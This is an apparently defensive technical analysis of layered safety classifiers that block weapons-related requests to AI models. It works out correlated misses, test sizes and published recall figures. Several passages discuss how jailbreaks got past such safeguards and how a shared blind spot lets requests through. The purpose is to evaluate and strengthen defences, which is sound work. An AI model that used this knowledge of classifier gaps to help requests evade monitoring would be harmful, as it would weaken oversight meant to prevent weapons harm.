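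The main limit on this evidence is that the attackers sought chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, which the constitution covers. The probe and the text classifier made different errors on these requests, but nobody trained them on a constitution with one sub-type removed and then tested them on that sub-type. The probe might do better than a text classifier there, because a large model's activations reflect chemistry and biology that no policy mentions. However, if the pipeline followed the policy and labelled such requests harmless, both would have learned from the same wrong labels. A different architecture therefore looks like a good remedy for a shared generator or shared templates, but a doubtful one for a shared policy.

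### What separate pipelines would restore

Once the developer has divided the real examples, using separate seeds takes no extra work, but it helps little if everything after the seeds is shared. The policy deserves the most effort, because an omission in it carries through every later step.

Two expert teams can use their work in different ways. Suppose each team, working alone, lists 90% of the sub-types that matter, and the teams' omissions are independent. Suppose also, as before, that the sub-types are equally common and that a layer catches 85% of requests of a listed sub-type and 30% of requests of any other sub-type.

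| Policy | Sub-types listed for both layers | Listed for one layer | Listed for neither | Weapons requests that both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team's policy for both layers | 90% | 0% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Each layer uses a different team's policy | 81% | 18% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Both layers use the two lists merged | 99% | 0% | 1% | 2.7% |

Merging the lists is better than keeping them apart, because each layer then learns the sub-types that either team thought of. This advantage depends on the layers still missing different requests within the listed sub-types. If the common policy raised the share of these requests that both layers miss from 2.25% to more than about 3.75%, separate policies would be better.

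Merging also spreads one team's wrong rules to both layers, such as a rule that a claimed profession makes a request acceptable. The sensible compromise is to pool the lists of dangerous sub-types, since an unnecessary entry causes only some false alarms, but keep separate rules for what counts as harmless.

A second policy team takes a lot of people's time, as the National Nuclear Security Administration's year of work with Anthropic suggests. Any expert who moves between the teams also brings the same assumptions to both.

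A second generator is cheap to run but may be hard to obtain. It has to produce dangerous requests when asked and make them realistic. A competitor is unlikely to lend its helpful-only model. The developer could use an open-weight model, which may have less relevant knowledge, or a different model of its own. Evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that models from the same company share only slightly more mistakes than models from different companies, so the developer may lose little independence by using its own. Each extra generator also creates another set of dangerous text to secure.

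Separate labellers and filters are easier to arrange, because they only have to judge text, not write it. If one layer's filter discards a strange request that the other layer's filter keeps, the other layer can still be trained on it. Developers can get part of this benefit from a single filter by sending the examples it rejects to a human expert.

By comparison, a layer that works differently needs little extra computation. Anthropic puts the extra computation for its whole system, including the probe, at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, versus 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers. A developer with one policy and one generator would therefore do best to vary the architecture first, then use its scarce expert time to have a second team look for what the policy leaves out.

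## Which design lets fewer requests through, and how many test cases it takes to know

The copy design keeps each layer strong, but the layers can miss the same requests. Fully splitting the examples reduces this overlap at the expense of making the layers weaker. The joint miss rate reflects both effects, so we can use it to rank the designs.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Take two layers that each miss a share *m* of weapons requests. If their misses are independent, both miss *m*² of the requests. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss *m*. The error correlation φ (phi) measures where a pair of layers falls between these cases, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones:

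φ = (joint miss rate − *m*²) / (*m* − *m*²)

The bottom of the fraction equals *m*(1 − *m*), so

joint miss rate = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the share of requests that two independent layers would let through, and the second is the additional share that gets through because the layers' misses are correlated. With *m* at 10% and φ at 0.5, the first term is 1% and the second is 4.5%, so most of what gets past two strong layers comes from the correlation.

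φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. For layers with equal miss rates it is the same as the error consistency *k* used earlier to compare labellers. It drops below 0 if each layer mostly misses requests that the other catches.

### Copy design against full split

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each layer in the copy design misses 10% of weapons requests and φ is 0.5. In the full split, each layer misses 25%, as in the earlier example, but φ is only 0.1. The copy design then lets through 5.5% of weapons requests (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), and the full split lets through 8.1% (0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.1875).

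The two designs miss the same share of catastrophic requests when the split stack's joint miss rate is 5.5%. Solving 0.9*m*² + 0.1*m* = 0.055, where *m* is each layer's miss rate, gives *m* ≈ 19.8%. Splitting therefore lets fewer of these requests through only if it lowers each layer's recall by less than about ten percentage points.

By the rough rule from the case for copying, halving the examples raises a 10% miss rate to at most 20%. At 20%, the split stack would let through 5.6% of catastrophic requests, about the same as the copy design. The copy design is clearly better only if splitting raises miss rates more than the rule predicts, for instance by leaving one layer with no examples of some sub-types. Even then, the other layer would have all the examples of those sub-types, which lowers φ and partly offsets the higher miss rates.

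The last three columns of the table give the break-even point, the highest miss rate a split layer can have before the copy design becomes better.

| φ in the copy design | Copy stack's joint miss rate | Break-even if the split's φ is 0 | If it is 0.1 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 19.2% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 23.5% | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27.0% | 23.5% | 17.3% |
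| 0.9 | 9.1% | 30.2% | 26.7% | 20.5% |

When split layers miss 25% of requests, the split design lets fewer through than the copy design only in the bottom two rows. If the split design's φ is 0.1, the copy design's φ has to exceed 0.79 for the split to do better. Two classifiers of the same type, trained on the same 400 weapons requests, could plausibly have a φ that high, but a probe and a text classifier probably wouldn't.

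A φ of 0.1 is optimistic for the split because some requests are hard for any classifier. Suppose a fifth of weapons requests are hard, and each split layer misses 70% of those and 13.75% of the rest, which is still 25% overall. Even if the two layers' misses are independent within each group, 11.3% of weapons requests get past both layers, and φ is 0.27. That is worse than the copy design's worst case of 10%, since its two layers each miss 10% and can't jointly miss more than that.

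### Synthetic fill and the undivided baseline

The same formula applies to the other two designs. In the undivided baseline, each layer also has all the harmless requests, so it might miss slightly less than in the copy design, but φ should be higher. Synthetic fill should fall between the copy design and the full split on both miss rate and φ, if the generated requests are good and the shared pipeline doesn't give the layers too many of the same gaps.

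| Design | Each layer misses | φ | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided baseline | 9.5% | 0.6 | 6.1% |
| Copy design | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Synthetic fill | 15% | 0.3 | 6.1% |
| Full split | 25% | 0.1 | 8.1% |

These values are guesses, and small changes to them reorder the top three designs. If the baseline's φ were 0.5, the same as the copy design's, the baseline would let through 5.2% and rank first. The copy design is worth using only if dividing the harmless requests lowers φ by at least about 0.035, and the theory behind it gives little reason to expect a reduction that large when harmless examples are plentiful. Synthetic fill beats the copy design if its φ is below about 0.25, and beats the full split if its φ is below about 0.46.

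φ is also an average, and it can hide a hole. In the earlier example of a policy that omitted export controls, where a model relabelled the real examples to match, 49% of export-control requests got past both layers. The φ for that whole stack works out at only about 0.1, because those requests were 5% of the total. An attacker who finds the gap will send nothing else.

The gap between 5.5% and 8.1% may matter less than it seems against a persistent attacker. If every try were independent, the attacker would need about 18 tries on average to get one answer past the copy stack and 12 to get one past the split stack. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI expects a weapon-builder to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and counts on refusals and bans to slow them down. Either 17 or 11 blocked requests should be enough to get an account reviewed. A blind spot shared by the classifiers is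 more dangerous, because requests that fall into it aren't blocked.

### Paying for two layers in false alarms

If either layer can block a request, their false alarms add up. When each layer flags a share *f* of harmless requests and ψ is the correlation between their false alarms, the stack flags

2*f* − *f*² − ψ*f*(1 − *f*).

With *f* at 0.1%, the stack flags 0.2% of harmless requests if the layers' false alarms are unrelated, 0.15% if ψ is 0.5, and 0.1% if they are identical. Making the layers different reduces the catastrophic requests that both layers miss, but the stack then refuses more harmless requests.

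A fair comparison holds both designs to the same limit on false alarms across the whole stack. Suppose that limit is 0.1% of harmless requests, and that false alarms are as correlated as misses in each design. Each copy layer can then flag about 0.067% of harmless requests, and each split layer about 0.053%. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the copy layer's miss rate rises from 10% to 12.2% and the split layer's from 25% to 31.3%. If φ stays the same, the joint miss rate becomes 6.9% for the copy design and 11.9% for the split design, so the gap between them nearly doubles.

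Anthropic's own figures show a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that the older system, with separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073% of production traffic, while the single exchange classifier that replaced it refused 0.038%. The models differed too, so having two classifiers may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also found that their probe, the layer whose mistakes differ most from the others', flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

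Developers can't just accept the extra refusals. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

### How many held-out requests a test needs

All of this depends on *m* and φ, which the developer would have to measure on real weapons requests that neither layer has trained on.

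The simplest result to interpret is a test with no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result in *n* independent test requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. A developer therefore needs about 300 held-out requests with no joint misses to show that the rate is below 1%. Seeing no joint misses in 40 requests shows only that the rate is below about 7%, and a stack with a true rate of 5.5% would get that result about 10% of the time.

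Comparing two designs takes far more test cases. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. If one design lets through 5.5% of catastrophic requests and the other 8.1%, meeting that target with separate samples takes about 1,440 requests per design, or 2,880 in all.

The developer can avoid needing most of these test cases by running both stacks on the same requests. Only requests that one stack catches and the other misses help tell the designs apart, so the reduction depends on how much the two stacks' failures overlap.

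| Test | Different real requests needed |
|---|---|
| Separate requests for each design | 2,880 |
| Same requests, the designs' failures unrelated | 1,450 |
| Same requests, failures correlated at 0.5 | 740 |
| Same requests, and the split stack misses everything that the copy stack misses | 300 |

Two designs trained on the same pool probably fail on many of the same requests, so 740 is a reasonable guess for the number of test cases needed. The developer in the running example has 400.

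Requests held out for testing can't be used for training. Holding out 300 of the 400 leaves 100 for training, which by Wang's rule doubles the error in each copy layer's weights. A four-way full split would cause the same loss, so the developer would lose the advantage of copying by holding out enough requests to measure it.

Cross-validation, which the ovarian study used, partly solves this problem. The developer splits the 400 requests into five groups, keeping each attacker's requests together, and tests each group on a stack trained on the other four. The developer then trains the final stack on all 400. This takes five extra training runs per design, and the tested stacks, trained on 320 requests, should be slightly worse than the final one. Even 400 test requests are too few to compare the designs reliably. If 22 of them (5.5%) got past the copy stack, the 95% confidence interval for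 its true rate would run from about 3.7% to 8.2%, which just includes the split stack's 8.1%. If the two designs' failures are correlated at 0.5, testing both on all 400 would detect the difference a little over half the time.

Live traffic keeps bringing new weapons requests, but the ones that both layers miss can't be counted because they raise no flag. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and their method assumes that the rounds are independent. Applied to safeguards, it estimates the total number of requests by multiplying the numbers that each layer caught and dividing by the number that both caught. Of 1,000 weapons requests, the copy layers would catch 900 each and 855 in common, which gives an estimated total of 947. Together they would flag 945, so the method would estimate about two joint misses when there were 55.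 For the split stack, it would estimate about 49 when there were 81. The method makes correlated layers look much safer than they are, and here it would exaggerate the copy design's lead.

### Test requests with the same gaps as the layers

The 3/*n* rule covers only requests like those in the test. If 5% of real weapons requests are of a kind missing from the test set, and 49% of those get past both layers, zero misses on 300 test requests is compatible with a joint miss rate of about 3.4% instead of 1%. Such gaps arise when the test requests come from the same policy or attackers as the training data.

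Cunningham and colleagues report that paid attackers in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the company's cascade of two text classifiers. None of them found a jailbreak that drew answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

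A comparison based on many attempts can also be imprecise, because the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of failures. Anthropic's older pair of classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the newer exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. It may well be better, since it closes a gap that attackers were using, but the counts alone don't establish that.

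Similar test requests provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 300 test requests consist of ten variants each of 30 attack tricks, and the outcomes for variants of one trick are correlated at 0.5, the test is about as precise as one with 55 independent requests. Finding no joint misses would then put the joint miss rate below about 5.5%, which couldn't rule out even the invented rate for the copy stack.

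### What developers publish

OpenAI has published recall figures for its weapons monitors in several system cards. The table gives the figures from three of these cards, starting with the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

| Model | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Number of harmful test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Topical classifier, biology against other topics | 96.0% | Not stated |
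| ChatGPT agent | Reasoning monitor, dangerous against other biology | 83.8% | Not stated |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | The same two monitors, with the figures reprinted | 96.0% and 83.8% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Whole monitoring system, biology | 94.8% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 | Whole monitoring system, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not stated |

The biology figures of 83.8% and 94.8% come from different tests, so they don't show an improvement. The first test measured one stage on deliberately hard cases, while the second measured the whole system on a mixture of borderline production traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. The GPT-5.6 table also lists recall without a false-positive rate.

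Without the number of cases, a reader can't tell how precise the figures are. If the 94.8% comes from 100 harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 89% to 98%. With 1,000 cases, it would be roughly 93% to 96%. The same card reports an early recall of 93.5% on prompts from red-teamers who attempted six new tasks related to novel biological threats, again without the number of cases.

The GPT-5.6 figures do allow a rough estimate of error correlation, which OpenAI doesn't make. On biology, the card gives a recall of 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers, alongside the 94.8% overall. An average of the two would lie between them, so the overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If all three figures describe the same cases, the prompt check misses 12.3%, the answer check 10.3%, and both together 5.2%. Independent checks would both miss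 only 1.3%. With unequal miss rates, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

which gives a φ of about 0.39. For cybersecurity, where the two checks had recalls of 74.9% and 79.8%, φ comes out at about 0.82, so the second check added very little. These are two readings of one exchange by closely related monitors, and layers trained on different data could behave differently. Still, they suggest that a φ of 0.4 or more isn't far-fetched for a real system.

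The more useful pair would be the monitor and the model's own refusals, which OpenAI trains separately. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe answer to 94.3% of severe biology requests. If that figure and the monitor's 94.8% applied to the same requests, about 0.3% would get past both if their misses were independent, 2.9% if the misses had a correlation (φ) of 0.5, and 5.2% at most. The card reports the two figures separately, which isn't enough to tell which estimate is closest.

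The GPT-5 card comes closer to a joint figure for the model and its monitor. People on the Gray Swan arena, a platform for attacking AI models, made 28,367 attempts on ten weapons tasks and submitted 277 jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were harmless answers that the grading had marked as harmful.

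How strongly this suggests that the two layers fail separately depends on whether the 58 cases are independent. If they are, the 3/*n* rule puts the monitor's miss rate on such jailbreaks at no more than about 5%. But if the monitor would catch or miss all ten examples of a kind together, OpenAI ran only six tests, and the upper bound rises to 39%. A monitor that missed 16% of jailbreaks, as this one did on OpenAI's hard test set, would catch all six about a third of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, which had seen the monitor's design and OpenAI's biological content policy, did find a jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI said it was patching it.

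Test sets of severe cases are often small. As thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, OpenAI tested a classifier for misaligned behaviour on 21 severe transcripts and it caught 20. Its recall dropped to 69% on 63 borderline ones. By the same kind of calculation as above, catching 20 out of 21 is compatible with a miss rate of about 21%. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a biology test in a later OpenAI card that also uses 21 cases, which are unpublished laboratory results from seven academics. That test measures what the model can do and does not measure the monitors, but it shows how hard it is to get unseen biological data.

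Outside tests can detect large differences between safeguards, but probably not the differences between these designs. With BioTIER, SecureBio's set of test requests, about 100 hazardous prompts per model are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 17 percentage points, such as the one between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the copy design with the full split would probably take 740 prompts. BioTIER has only 542 expert-written prompts in three tiers, and only one tier covers the narrow, highest-risk topics, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

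SecureBio also found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and it now repeats the test regularly. Most models' results changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign prompts to about 57%. A joint miss rate measured at launch may therefore be out of date within weeks. The developer would have to repeat its own test after every such change, and each time it adjusts a layer in response to the results, the held-out requests become a slightly less reliable test of how the layers handle unseen ones.
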